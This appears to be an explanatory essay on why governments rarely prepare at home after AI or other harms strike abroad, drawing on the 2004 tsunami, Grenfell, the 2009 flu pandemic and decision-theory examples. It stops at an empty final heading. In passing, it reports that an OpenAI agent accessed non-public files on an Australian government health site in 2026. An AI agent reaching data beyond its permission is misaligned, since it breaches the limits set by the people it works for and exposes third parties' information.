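# Why AI harms in other countries rarely lead governments to prepare at home

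## What it means for a risk to arrive first in another country

A disease, a banking panic, a computer attack or a faulty product often damages one country before it does similar damage in another. The second country's government can use the time in between to find out what happened and prepare, but quite often it finds out and still does not prepare. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem, because people in many countries use the same few systems, and any of those countries may be the first to suffer from a fault in one of them.

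A harm abroad is damage that a given kind of risk causes in another jurisdiction before it causes any at home. A jurisdiction is any territory with the authority to make its own laws and regulations, whether a country, the European Union, or a state such as California. An accident in Texas therefore counts as abroad for a California regulator.

Preparation means steps that a government takes before a harm reaches home and that would make it less likely or less damaging. Steps taken afterwards are response. Buying a vaccine is preparation if a government does it before its first case, and response if it does it a month into the outbreak. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, also counts the capacity to respond to and recover from disasters already under way, along with contingency plans, stockpiles and field exercises. Preparation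 is also different from regulation. A government can prepare without passing a law, for instance by repairing its own computers, and a legislature can pass a law that arrives too late to prepare anyone or that would not have stopped the harm.

Lead time is the time between the first harm abroad and the first comparable harm at home. For example, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2004), which runs the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, published a timeline of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, with some entries still awaiting verification. The waves began to strike northern Sumatra at about 3:15 p.m. Hawaii time, Sri Lanka at about 4:45 and the Maldives at about 6:30. Sri Lanka therefore had a lead time of about an hour and a half, and the Maldives had a little over three hours. The usable part is always shorter, because it starts only when the home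 government hears the news and ends when it is too late to act.

### AI incidents and the systems behind them

Most discussion of AI incidents starts from a definition by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to people's physical or mental health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition includes harm from deliberate misuse. Near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, belong to a separate class called AI hazards.

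Laws define narrower classes of incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compared several of these laws in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" in nearly every category requires that harm has already occurred. California's SB 53 (2025) sets thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that reached 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below both California thresholds. It would still be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, and a foreign government might well want to know about it.

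A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. Companies other than the developer build it into their products, so one flaw in the model can appear in all of them.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. There are few such companies, and most countries have none.

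An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on software, websites or other tools. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it, but an agent can do damage directly, including in another country. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026.

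### Four ways a harm in one place bears on another

Spread is the simplest. The harm itself travels, as COVID-19 did when an infected passenger got off a plane.

In transmission, harm passes along a financial or technical link, and the damage in the second country may look quite different from the damage in the first. For example, when a government defaults, a bank in a neighbouring country that had lent to it may no longer be able to lend to anyone else. Some crises spread much further than others. Those that began in Mexico in 1994, Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 moved quickly across emerging markets, while Argentina's in 2001 did little damage abroad except in neighbouring Uruguay, as Mauro and Yafeh note in *Financial Crises of the Future*.

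Two countries have a common exposure when they rely on the same product or share the same weakness. What failed in one can then fail in the other, even if nothing passes between them. For example, if hospitals in both countries run a program with the same security flaw, an attacker who finds the flaw in one country can exploit it in the other.

Finally, two authorities can make the same mistake separately. Britain and Dubai both had a "stay put" policy, which told tower block residents to remain in their flats if a fire started elsewhere in the building. The policy works only if the fire stays where it started. In June 2017 fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. Dubai abandoned its own policy the next year and now requires an evacuation plan, according to Inside Housing's *UK global outlier on stay put policy, expert tells Grenfell Inquiry*.

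Real events mix these patterns, and economists have long argued over which one explains a given run of crises. Masson (1998), in *Contagion*, distinguished three reasons crises occur together: an outside cause, such as a rise in American interest rates; trade between the affected countries; and sudden shifts in investors' expectations. He argued that only the last can produce true contagion. *Discriminating Contagion*, an IMF working paper from 2000, covered 19 emerging markets in the Mexican, Asian and Russian crises and found that trade and financial links did not explain the whole pattern. Investors also turned against countries whose visible economic weaknesses resembled those of the first country hit, so shared weaknesses helped determine which countries suffered even when panic spread the crisis.

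The distinction affects what a government should do. Where a harm spreads or passes along a link, the event abroad raises the danger at home. Helping the other country contain it therefore protects the home country too, and closing a border or cutting the link may delay the harm. Where the countries share an exposure or repeat the same mistake, the danger already existed at home and the event abroad only reveals it. Even perfect containment abroad would not reduce that danger, so it is more useful for the government to look for the same product or rule at home. A comparable harm may occur there next week, in ten years or never, so the government may have a long time to prepare but can easily waste it.

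### From detection to action

Before a harm abroad leads to preparation at home, someone has to detect the harm and report it, and an authority in the home country has to receive the report, judge that it is relevant there, and act. The UN disaster office (UNDRR) describes warning systems for natural hazards in similar terms, and warns in *Early warning system* (2017) that if one component fails, the whole system could fail.

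When a harm arrives and nobody is ready, an outsider can't tell which of these links broke. After the 2004 tsunami, it was clear that people on the Sri Lankan coast had had no warning, but four explanations in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* put the break in at least three different places. Nirj Deva, a member of the European Parliament who was in Sri Lanka, wanted to know why the people who monitor earthquakes had told nobody. Charles McCreery, the director of the Hawaiian centre, said it had no contacts in its address book for that part of the world. Tad Murty, a retired Canadian researcher, said the scientists had tried every possible way to raise the alarm and nobody in the Indian Ocean countries really responded. Conrad Lautenbacher, NOAA's administrator, said those countries had chosen not to spend the money on a monitoring system.

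The timeline supports more than one of these explanations. The Indian Ocean had no warning buoys, so the centre could not confirm that there was a wave. Its staff also put the earthquake at about magnitude 8.0 at first, when it was 9.0. Their first evidence of a destructive tsunami was a Reuters story posted at 7:12, almost two and a half hours after the waves reached Sri Lanka. But NOAA acknowledged that calls for a warning programme outside the Pacific went back to 1985. Those calls had led to very little.

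Warnings worked better farther west, though perhaps not as well as the official history suggests. The National Weather Service's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004* credits the centre with helping to alert East African nations "well in advance", possibly saving thousands of lives. But the timeline puts the conference call with the US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius at 10:15, when the waves had already crossed Mauritius and were reaching the northernmost part of Africa's east coast, so the call could have helped only people on shores the waves had not yet reached.

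Buoys would have helped with detection, but warnings also require a list of people to contact, and the governments that receive them need a plan for clearing beaches. Reporting can also fail for largely unrelated reasons. In *Learning from disaster*, Featherstone (2014) found that many national disaster authorities lack the resources to record their own lessons consistently, so much of what they learn never leaves the office. More money would help those authorities, but it would not have helped in the Australian case, where OpenAI took months to disclose what its agent had done, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026). A company that can report but is slow to do so needs a legal deadline.

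The hardest failure to spot is a wrong judgement about whether a foreign warning applies at home, because every earlier step has worked. In February 2015 a large fire at The Torch, a tower in Dubai, involved aluminium composite panels on the outside of the building. Peter Holland, the British government's chief fire and rescue adviser, emailed Brian Martin, who was responsible for guidance on building regulations and fire safety. Martin reassured his seniors. The Grenfell fire came two years and four months after the Dubai fire. Inside Housing's *Government official lulled seniors into false sense of security* reports his admission to the Grenfell inquiry that he had "lulled" them into a false sense of security. Civil Service World's *Grenfell Inquiry* quotes his defence that he had said such a fire shouldn't happen, not that it couldn't. He knew when he said it that a significant part of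 the industry did not understand the guidance. More emails about Dubai would probably have got the same answer, but an inspection of what builders had actually fixed to British towers might have changed it.

Officials may fail to act even when they believe a warning. Israeli leaders had warning before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but hesitated to mobilise, because doing so would hurt the economy and might push Egypt and Syria towards war. In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) uses the case to argue against sorting warnings into successes and failures. She scores analysis, communication and political reception separately, and argues that calling a whole warning a failure leads to scapegoating and misdirected reform. She adds that fixes can conflict, since an agency that speeds up its warnings has less time to check them.

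When a warning fails, the fault sometimes lies with the warner rather than the receiving government. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can fail because of how it is made. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reviewed cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014 and concluded that people tend to overestimate how many warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively. Many of the warnings were vague or hedged. An authority may also receive a good report, study it, and correctly decide that the danger does not apply at home, which can also look like doing nothing.

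### The argument in five steps

Giving a harm abroad less weight than an equally informative harm at home would get is called discounting here. The case for better warning about AI harms across borders can be set out as an argument in which discounting is the third step:

1. A harm abroad is evidence about risk at home.
2. Governments learn of it in time to prepare.
3. They give it less weight than it deserves.
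4. AI harms are alike in these respects.
5. Better reporting and warning would therefore bring earlier preparation.

Any of these could be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test, and the tests follow in turn.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives this conclusion official backing. It proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that policymakers can learn from AI harms "identified elsewhere in the world" and prevent similar ones. The framework helps governments learn about harms, but it leaves each country free to respond as it likes and offers no guidance on preventive or corrective action. Tsunami detection once raised a similar hope. Shirkhodai, an expert quoted in Pacific Disaster Center's *Twenty years after the world's deadliest tsunami*, says detection is "just the beginning," although the general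 view in 2004 was that a system able to detect a hazard had solved the problem.

The argument's explanation, that governments discount foreign harms, is also in tension with its remedy, a reporting law. If governments already learn of these harms in time and discount them, better reports would lead to earlier preparation only if they also made officials give those harms more weight, for instance by naming a product in use at home. The case for reporting is much easier to make if governments do not learn of AI harms in time because companies keep incidents to themselves, but then discounting cannot explain the lack of preparation.

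## When it is reasonable to give a foreign harm less weight

A government that does nothing about a harm abroad may have judged correctly. It discounts the harm only if an equally informative harm at home would have raised its estimate of the domestic danger more. Officials who dismiss foreign and domestic accidents alike are complacent, which may be worse, but they are not discounting. Giving a foreign accident little weight is reasonable if it involved a machine that nobody at home owns. A government also isn't discounting if it never heard of the accident, or if it took the news seriously but had no money or staff to act on it.

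An investigator who suspects that a government failed to act because it discounted a foreign harm has to rule out other explanations. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda on global catastrophic risks (GCR), proposed four questions about each turning point in the pandemic: what information people had, how they decided, whether they had the capacity to carry out the decision, and how they communicated it. Discounting is a fault in how officials decide, so it can explain inaction only where they had the information and could have acted on it.

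### How far the news should move an estimate

Whether a harm abroad is evidence about risk at home depends on what the two places share. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × k

Here k is the probability of the foreign harm if a comparable harm is coming at home, divided by its probability if none is coming. If k is 1, the foreign harm is no evidence either way. The more causes the two places share, the higher k is. It can also fall below 1, for instance if an accident abroad leads the manufacturer to repair every copy of a product. Discounting means using a smaller k for a foreign event than for a home event when both deserve the same k.

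Suppose an AI system that dispatches ambulances fails in a foreign city, and people die waiting. Two other governments had each put the chance of a similar disaster at home in the next year at 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. The first country's ambulance services use the same system, and a flaw in it could cause both disasters. The factor k, which multiplies the odds, is therefore 10, so the odds become 20 to 98 and the chance rises to about 17%. The second country uses a different system, but its dispatchers may also trust their screens too much, so the foreign failure is still some evidence of risk at home. In this case k is only 1.5, and the chance rises to about 3%.

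Distance is not part of this calculation, so "it happened abroad" justifies a low k only when it stands for a specific difference, such as other equipment or stricter rules. An official who gives a foreign harm little weight should be able to name that difference. McConnell, Stern and Boin (2020), in *Leading in a crisis*, advised governments on learning from one another's COVID-19 policies. They warned that a lesson may depend on local conditions such as spare hospital capacity or trust in government. They also warned against the "not invented here" attitude, in which officials ignore outside experience or define themselves against it.

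### When preparation pays

A higher chance of harm does not by itself justify preparing, because preparation costs money. Let p be the chance of harm, C the cost of preparing, L the loss if the harm comes, and r the share of that loss that preparation would avoid. A government that does nothing expects to lose p × L. One that prepares pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − r) × L. Preparing is therefore cheaper when

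p > C / (r × L)

If preparation avoids the whole loss, r is 1 and the threshold is C / L. Weather forecasters have long used this version. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning forecasts, credits it to Thompson (1952).

In the ambulance example, let C be 5, L be 100 and r be 0.5. The threshold is then 10%.

| | Chance of harm | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of preparing |
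|---|---|---|---|
| Either country, before the news | 2% | 2 | 6 |
| Different system, after the news | 3% | 3 | 6.5 |
| Same system, after the news | 17% | 17 | 13.5 |

The same news justifies preparing in the first country and waiting in the second.

Discounting does not always change what a government does. If the first government used a k of 7 instead of 10, its estimate would be 12.5% and it would still prepare. With a k of 4, its estimate would be only about 7.5% and it would not prepare. If the possible loss were much larger, with an L of 1,000, the threshold would be 1%. Both governments should then have prepared before anything went wrong abroad, so critics who accused them of ignoring a foreign warning would be dating the mistake too late.

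### What lead time changes

The discussion so far assumes that the government must decide at once, but it can often wait for a foreign investigation to report. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the weather forecasters' rule to the choice between deciding now and waiting, which depends on the benefit of deciding early and on how much the next forecast might change. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) measures the loss from waiting as the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action taken later.

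Suppose investigators will report on the ambulance failure in a month, with a one-in-three chance of finding a fault that the first country's installation shares. If they find one, that country's estimate rises from 17% to 51%. Otherwise it falls to zero. The expected cost is 13.5 if the government prepares today and about 10.2 if it waits for the report, because two times in three it doesn't have to spend the 5. This assumes that no disaster happens in the meantime. If more than about two-fifths of the danger falls in the period that waiting would leave unprotected, the government does better to prepare at once.

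Waiting has no value if the government will learn nothing more, or if preparation takes longer than the time left. In the second case, each week of delay reduces r further.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

People who think governments take foreign alarms too seriously can cite Britain's response to the H1N1 influenza, or "swine flu", of 2009. One critic called it a "hugely expensive farce", in The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*. Laboratories confirmed human cases in Mexico and the United States on 23 April, and Britain confirmed its first two on 27 April. The British government then arranged to buy enough vaccine for the whole population. The chief medical officer warned that as many as 65,000 people could die, according to The Independent's *Swine flu plan cost £1.2bn but report praises response*. The official review, Hine's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), recorded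 457 deaths and put spending at about £655 million on preparedness and £587 million on the response. Britain had bought 90 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline but in the end took just under 35 million.

The virus did arrive, but officials overestimated how severe it would be. The first foreign reports made it look much deadlier than it was. By 27 April Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, about one in six, though tests had linked only 18 of the deaths to the new virus. Three weeks later the British government's scientific advisers estimated that the death rate was between 0.2% and 1.4%, and probably near the bottom of that range.

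The vaccine orders came after the first British cases, so strictly they were a response rather than preparation, but ministers still had to pay before they knew how bad the pandemic would be. They took the main decision on 11 May and confirmed it on 17 June. Their advisers believed that each person would need two doses, and the trial data showing that one was enough arrived only in October. If ministers had waited for those data, they could have halved the order, but a vaccine takes four to six months to make, so it would have arrived between February and April 2010. Hine found that virus activity had already fallen to a low level by 8 January.

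The cost rule gives a rough idea of whether the spending was reasonable. The government's own appraisal valued a saved life at £1.6 million, so 65,000 deaths would be a loss of £104 billion. If the response could have prevented one in ten of those deaths, spending £587 million was justified as long as the chance of a pandemic that severe was above about 6%. A sceptic could have put the chance lower, since British cases already looked milder in early May than those of the 1968 pandemic. But the advisers did not think they had enough information to conclude that the illness would stay mild, and the calculation leaves out hospital care and lost work; including them would lower the threshold. Given what ministers knew in June, the order was defensible but open to dispute.

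WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011) likewise says that critics should judge decisions only by what people knew at the time. The severity of the 2009 flu pandemic remained very uncertain well after countries had to order vaccine. In August 2009, American presidential advisers still thought 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States were possible, and the middle and top of that range proved about five times too high.

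People who defend a government's response should not rely on hindsight either. *We should not be complacent about our population-based public health response* points out that the 2009 H1N1 virus was mild enough for countries to do well without an effective response, so the good outcome does not prove that the plans worked. In *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, Leung and Nicoll (2010) listed several ways in which countries were lucky, including that some older people were already immune and that the virus responded to the stockpiled drugs.

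Some criticisms do not depend on hindsight. Baxter accepted a break clause, which allowed Britain to cancel later deliveries, but the other supplier, GlaxoSmithKline, refused one. With such a clause, a government can order early and still cancel deliveries if it learns that it doesn't need them. Hine also found that ministers chose to cover the whole population before officials had set out all the options.

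### False alarms and famous disasters

Even a sensible policy can produce many false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put modern prices on Aesop's fable. Answering an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total, while a wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. In the ambulance example, a government that prepares when the chance of disaster is 17% will see no disaster about five times in six.

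Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding to warnings. When Roulston and Smith assumed that people comply less as false alarms become more common, the best threshold for issuing a warning rose to a probability of about 58% in their simplest case, even where acting cost very little. This is a fair reason for caution about measures that need public cooperation, such as closing schools, but a much weaker reason not to check quietly which hospitals run a faulty program. Raising the threshold also helped little where events were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, cutting average costs by less than 5%.

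Another objection is that people choose their examples from famous disasters. The 2004 tsunami and the Grenfell fire are famous because disaster followed the warnings. Most outbreaks that the World Health Organization handles are short and local, and few people outside the affected area remember them.

Suppose a government hears of 100 foreign accidents, each with a 3% chance of being followed by a similar one at home, and ignores them all. It will suffer about three disasters. Using the figures from the ambulance example, preparing for all 100 would have cost 500 and saved 150, so the government was right to ignore them. Yet a historian who studied only the three disasters would find an ignored foreign warning before each one. If the chance were 17%, preparing would still have cost 500 but would have saved 850. To tell these two situations apart, the historian also has to count the foreign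 accidents that were not followed by one at home.

This objection does not excuse bad reasoning in a particular case. What Brian Martin knew before Grenfell about how well the industry understood the guidance was a reason to check British towers, whether or not a fire followed.

### What would show real discounting

The most direct evidence that officials discount foreign harms would be that they react differently to equally informative events at home and abroad. Suppose the same version of a program fails in the same way in a domestic hospital and a foreign one, and officials receive equally good reports of both. If they order checks at other hospitals only after the domestic failure, they are probably discounting the foreign one. The comparison should leave out help for victims and any inquiry the law requires, since a government owes those after a domestic harm whatever it thinks about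 future risk.

Researchers could also give officials incident reports that are identical except for a randomly assigned country, and ask each official how likely a similar harm is at home. This would measure officials' estimates directly, although they may answer a questionnaire more carefully than they read reports in their daily work.

A government's rush to prepare after the first AI harm at home is weaker evidence than it seems that it gave foreign harms too little weight. The domestic harm removes doubts about whether local equipment or rules offer protection, so officials should raise their estimate of the risk at home, sometimes by a lot. The rush suggests they had discounted foreign harms too heavily only if they already knew their country shared the weakness and the measures they took would have been worthwhile before the domestic harm. Even then, the psychological and political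 causes of the delay would still need explaining.

It is hard to find two equally informative events. *Towards a sane and rational approach to management of Influenza H1N1 2009*, dated 7 May 2009, criticized the fact that the outbreak had severely disrupted travel to and from Mexico but not to New York City, which also had many confirmed cases. But there was some reason to treat the two places differently, because on 30 April Mexico had 26 confirmed cases and seven deaths, while the United States had 91 confirmed cases and one confirmed death.

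## Why governments give foreign harms too little weight

An official who has read a good report of a foreign disaster and has the power to order inspections at home may still do nothing. Psychologists, political scientists and safety researchers explain this in different ways, and their explanations call for different remedies. An inspection might correct officials who wrongly believe that their own country is different, but it would change nothing if officials accept the danger and expect no credit for reducing it.

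### Judging the other place to be different

In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods describe how people who review accidents tend to focus on differences, real or imagined, between their own situation and the place, people and circumstances of the accident. They treat each difference as a reason to think the accident couldn't happen where they are. Because some of the differences are real, the reviewers can believe they have been careful.

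In their case, a chemical fire broke out in the clean room of a large high-technology factory during maintenance on a machine. Safety systems detected the fire, cut off the flow of chemicals and put it out. By almost any standard this was a well-run organisation, yet its managers, safety officers and workers all took a narrow view of the fire and so missed much of what they could have learned from it. This single case shows that even competent people can have this habit, but not how common it is.

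Most features of an accident are unrelated to its cause. In the ambulance example, a different language, poorer hospitals and worse traffic can feel like reasons for a low k, though none of them has anything to do with a flaw in software that both cities use.

An official who compares only the equipment involved in a foreign disaster with the equipment used at home can miss organisational and cultural similarities. In *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, Taylor, Carhart and colleagues examined the investigations that followed twelve disasters in a range of hazardous industries. The engineering failures were very different, but the organisational and cultural conditions behind them were much alike. However, the study covered only disasters. If the same conditions are just as common in organisations that never have one, finding them at home is little evidence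 of danger.

Research on psychological distance suggests why officials easily engage in "differencing", or dismissing a harm elsewhere by focusing on how the circumstances differ from their own. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argue that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in space, time or social relation. An official may imagine a fire in her own city as smoke in a particular stairwell, and a fire overseas as a building safety issue. But thinking abstractly about a danger is different from thinking it unlikely, so this research better explains why officials lack urgency than why they misjudge the likelihood of harm.

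In *Conclusions*, the sociologist Zinn (2021) applies a similar idea to early 2020, arguing that Western countries had long regarded China, and Asia generally, as a distant "Other" whose living habits made it a source of infectious disease. Their policy was to contain diseases where they emerged and isolate any infected travellers who got through. Because other countries had contained SARS, MERS and Ebola regionally, Western governments could feel that they had plenty of time and that their advanced health systems would cope.

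Zinn also gives more ordinary reasons for the slow response. Scientific evidence was thin, infections were still few, and restrictions would be expensive and politically embarrassing if the disease turned out to be mild. His essay offers no way to separate these reasons from prejudice. His most suggestive example, face masks, is also ambiguous. Some people in the West saw masks as an Asian cultural oddity, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings only on 3 April 2020. But Zinn attributes the change in official advice mainly to a shift from asking whether masks protect the wearer to asking whether they protect the community.

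Differencing means discounting a harm because the country where it happened seems different from one's own. If it is a large part of the explanation, we would expect officials to start preparing when the harm reaches a country they see as similar to theirs, even if an earlier harm elsewhere was just as informative. This test is imperfect for a disease, because a second affected country is also new evidence that the disease spreads. Memos listing differences that nobody had checked would be better evidence of differencing.

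### Voters who do not reward preparation

An elected official can take a foreign warning seriously and still have little to gain by acting on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether the president's party did better in US counties where the federal government had spent more on disasters. They used data from about 3,100 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for the national result in each election.

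When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or about $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on the vote.

The government's budget also favored relief. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, although preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7 in that cycle, and about $15 when they included later years. In the cost rule, p × r × L was about seven times C. These savings are averages, and a government that has already paid for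 the most urgent projects would save less on the next one.

Voters may have been rewarding direct payments rather than favoring relief over preparedness. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for instance as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes, and neither did preparedness spending. Preparedness spending seldom reaches people as a personal payment, and Healy and Malhotra's estimate for the part that did is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.

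Ignorance may matter too. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in *Political Behavior* that compared the effects of living through a disaster with those of knowing about the policies. The researchers concluded that people oppose preparedness spending because they are uninformed or misinformed about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience of disasters. If so, a government or a newspaper could partly correct the missing reward by informing people.

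A more serious problem is that none of this research concerns foreign harms. Voters who give no credit for a flood wall would presumably give none whether the last flood was in Louisiana or in Bangladesh. Their indifference explains why governments prepare too little in general. It would explain why governments give foreign harms less weight than domestic ones only if voters began to reward preparedness after a harm at home, and there is little sign of that in Healy and Malhotra's figures. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief but not significantly more money for preparedness, even though official policy in the early years was to direct some of that money to recently damaged areas.

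If governments fail to prepare because voters don't reward them for it, then after the first harm at home they should give money to victims but do little to protect against the next harm. Bodies that never face voters, such as independent central banks, should also prepare better than elected ministers.

### Limited attention

Governments can work on only a few problems at once. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such an event moves a problem up the agenda and gives groups that already wanted policy change an opportunity to push for it. A foreign disaster is less likely to have this effect, because officials may learn of it from a report the public never sees, and there are no bereaved families at home to keep asking what the government has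 done.

Attention to one danger can also draw money away from another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government greatly increased its grants to fire services, mostly because of terrorism. If these grants count as preparedness, spending roughly doubled in Healy and Malhotra's figures, from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three before the 2004 election. Without the grants, it fell from $1.59 to $0.53. The increase also suggests that voters' indifference does not always prevent preparation, since a large enough shock at home evidently overcame it.

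News coverage could make foreign harms even easier to overlook. Kim, Santia and colleagues (2022), in *The curve not taken*, note that American news organisations have been cutting foreign reporting and policy coverage for decades. Journalists also tend to limit debate to the views that domestic politicians express, so a foreign failure that no politician at home mentions is unlikely to become a domestic issue.

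Kim and colleagues tested how readers respond when they do get such news. On 1 May 2020 they randomly assigned 848 US adults to read one of three stories, each made to look like a page from the *Wall Street Journal*. One story explained how South Korea had contained COVID-19 through mass testing and contact tracing, without shutting down its economy. Another compared case numbers in South Korea and the US without explaining South Korea's policies. The control story made no comparison. Readers then rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

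| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Policies compared | Only case numbers compared | No comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for measures like South Korea's | 5.53 | 5.34 | 5.22 |
| "South Korea mostly shut down its economy" (false) | 3.74 | 4.66 | 5.02 |
| The Trump administration was to blame for the wide spread in the US | 4.91 | 4.82 | 4.28 |

The story about policies significantly changed all three averages relative to the control story, although it did not correct Republicans' false belief about South Korea's economy. The story that compared only case numbers did not significantly change any of them. Readers who learned that another country was doing better did not become clearly more willing to copy it unless they also learned what it had done. The result on blame also matters for the electoral explanation, because voters who can compare their government with a more successful one have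 a reason to punish their own. Better foreign coverage might therefore create some of the missing electoral reward.

The effect on support for policies was small, about a third of a point. Kim and colleagues used a paid online sample in which 77% had four-year degrees, and participants answered right after reading. The United States had also already recorded at least 63,000 deaths, so the experiment shows that people can learn from another country during their own crisis, which is easier than learning from it beforehand.

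Still, these readers did not dismiss South Korea as too different to learn from. Kim and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center poll in which 84% of Americans thought their country could learn from others about the coronavirus. This is some evidence against differencing as an account of public opinion, though people can admire another country's solution and still believe their own country will escape the problem.

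Coverage probably explains less about how specialist officials respond, because their job is to follow such events. British officials discussed the Dubai tower fire in 2015, so they had noticed it. But if attention is the main constraint, preparation should depend more on the amount of coverage than on the weaknesses two countries share, and it should fade as the coverage does. A dramatic foreign disaster such as the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident should then prompt even governments with little exposure to the same danger to prepare.

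### Warnings that reach the wrong office

News of a foreign ambulance failure might first reach an embassy, which would report it to the foreign ministry. But the people who could order a check of the dispatch software work for the health ministry or a local ambulance service. Like the embassy, intelligence analysts and technical agencies are often able to judge a foreign danger well but unable to tell a hospital how to respond. They can pass the warning on, but it may arrive late or as one item in a long summary.

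A domestic failure usually involves the responsible body's own staff and equipment, so that body hears of it directly, unlike a foreign failure. A government can therefore give less weight to the foreign harm even if everyone in it judges the danger correctly. This is still discounting by the government, but training officials to think better about risk would not fix it.

Zinn describes a similar pattern in how rich countries dealt with epidemics. They had come to treat outbreaks in Asia, Africa and the Middle East as occasions for assistance, with the World Health Organization channelling technology and other resources to the affected countries. A government with this routine already has a way to respond to a foreign epidemic, and its aid officials can do their job properly without anyone checking hospital capacity at home. Zinn does not trace how a particular government handled a particular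 warning, so his account makes the mechanism plausible but does not test it.

Routing cannot explain the Dubai case, since the email about the fire reached Brian Martin, the official responsible for the relevant guidance.

Sometimes the right office receives the warning but lacks the money, staff or legal power to act. From outside, this looks the same as giving the harm too little weight. An investigator could tell the two apart by checking whether the office asked for money or powers, and who refused. If the main problem is that warnings reach the wrong office, or that the right office lacks the means to act, government archives should contain accurate warnings that went no further than an office without authority to act on them. Countries where one body both monitors foreign harms and can give orders at home should also prepare sooner.

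### Learning mainly from one's own failures

Officials remember a disaster at home, and it leads to an inquiry. Investigators can demand documents and examine the wreckage, while other governments have only what the affected country publishes. Governments therefore know more about their own failures, so some of the extra weight they give them is reasonable.

Peter Madsen studied American coal mines in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) and found that mining organisations learned from other organisations' disasters, as well as their own, how to prevent future ones. This is evidence against a general rule that organisations learn only from disasters they suffer themselves.

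But lessons spread easily between coal mines, which do similar work with similar equipment and answer to the same federal safety regulator. That regulator can order every mine to apply a lesson learned at one of them. National governments have no such regulator above them. The mines Madsen studied were also all in one country, so his result cannot show whether lessons from abroad have less effect.

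The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, did affect the chemical industry beyond India. According to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the industry had to consider seriously whether its strategies were enough to prevent major disasters. Companies also needed to win public trust, which gave them a strong reason to pay attention. For Americans, the disaster was not entirely foreign, because the plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company.

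Organisations also forget their own disasters. The same paper refers to *Organisations Have No Memory*, in which the chemical safety specialist Trevor Kletz rejects the idea that accidents happen because nobody knows how to prevent them. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, likewise treats failure to learn as a sign of a problem in an organisation's culture. Such a problem would presumably hinder learning from domestic accidents as well as foreign ones. The guide is fairly optimistic that organisations can improve, because industries with a long history of incident reporting have found ways to overcome the obstacles to learning.

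If experience at home matters most, governments that have already suffered one kind of harm should prepare for it sooner than others that receive the same warning. Zinn says Taiwan did so against COVID-19 after its failures with SARS in 2003. This advantage should last for years, until the people who remember the harm have left or the plans are out of date. An advantage that came only from news coverage would disappear much sooner.

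### Telling the explanations apart

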